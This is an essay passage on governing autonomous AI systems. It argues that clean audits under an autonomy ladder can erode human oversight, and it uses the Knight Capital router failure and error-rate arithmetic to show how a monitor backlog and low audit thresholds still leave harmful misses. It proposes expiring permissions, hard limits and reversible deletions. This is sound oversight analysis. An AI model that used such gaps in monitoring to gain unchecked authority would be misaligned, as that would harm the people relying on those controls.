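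Automated monitoring won't necessarily make a threat more credible. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations by a firm. If the regulator can't review all the flags, it may get a backlog instead of deterrence. In the formula, d depends on whether someone reads the flag and acts on it, so 1,800 false alarms a month may reduce d.

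### When a clean audit becomes a licence

A critic could object that the ladder will lead companies to give their systems too much freedom. A nervous manager would otherwise keep people involved, but under the ladder every clean audit is an argument for removing them, and a manager who wants to keep them has to explain why.

Knight's history supports part of this. Eight senior employees signed statements about the firm's controls, and the chief executive signed the yearly certification in March 2012, less than five months before the loss. All of them believed that Knight complied with the rule. The router was already autonomous before these reviews, but the reviews reassured the people who could have restricted it.

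The statistics also support the critic. The highest level of autonomy requires only evidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of closures are wrong. With 90,000 closures a month, the system could miss almost 90 attacks while meeting that standard, about ten times the nine the company thought it had missed.

Companies can make each permission expire, for example after three months or when the model changes, so that an overdue audit automatically reduces the system's authority. They should also keep the hard limits in place no matter how many audits find no problems. Suppose a system permanently deletes 100 old files a day, and an audit supports an error rate below 0.1 per cent. The system could still destroy something important every ten days, so the company should make deletions reversible before it considers giving the system more autonomy.

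The objection is weaker for routine alerts, because keeping people involved doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Someone who has to approve more than two closures a minute will soon approve them without reading them.
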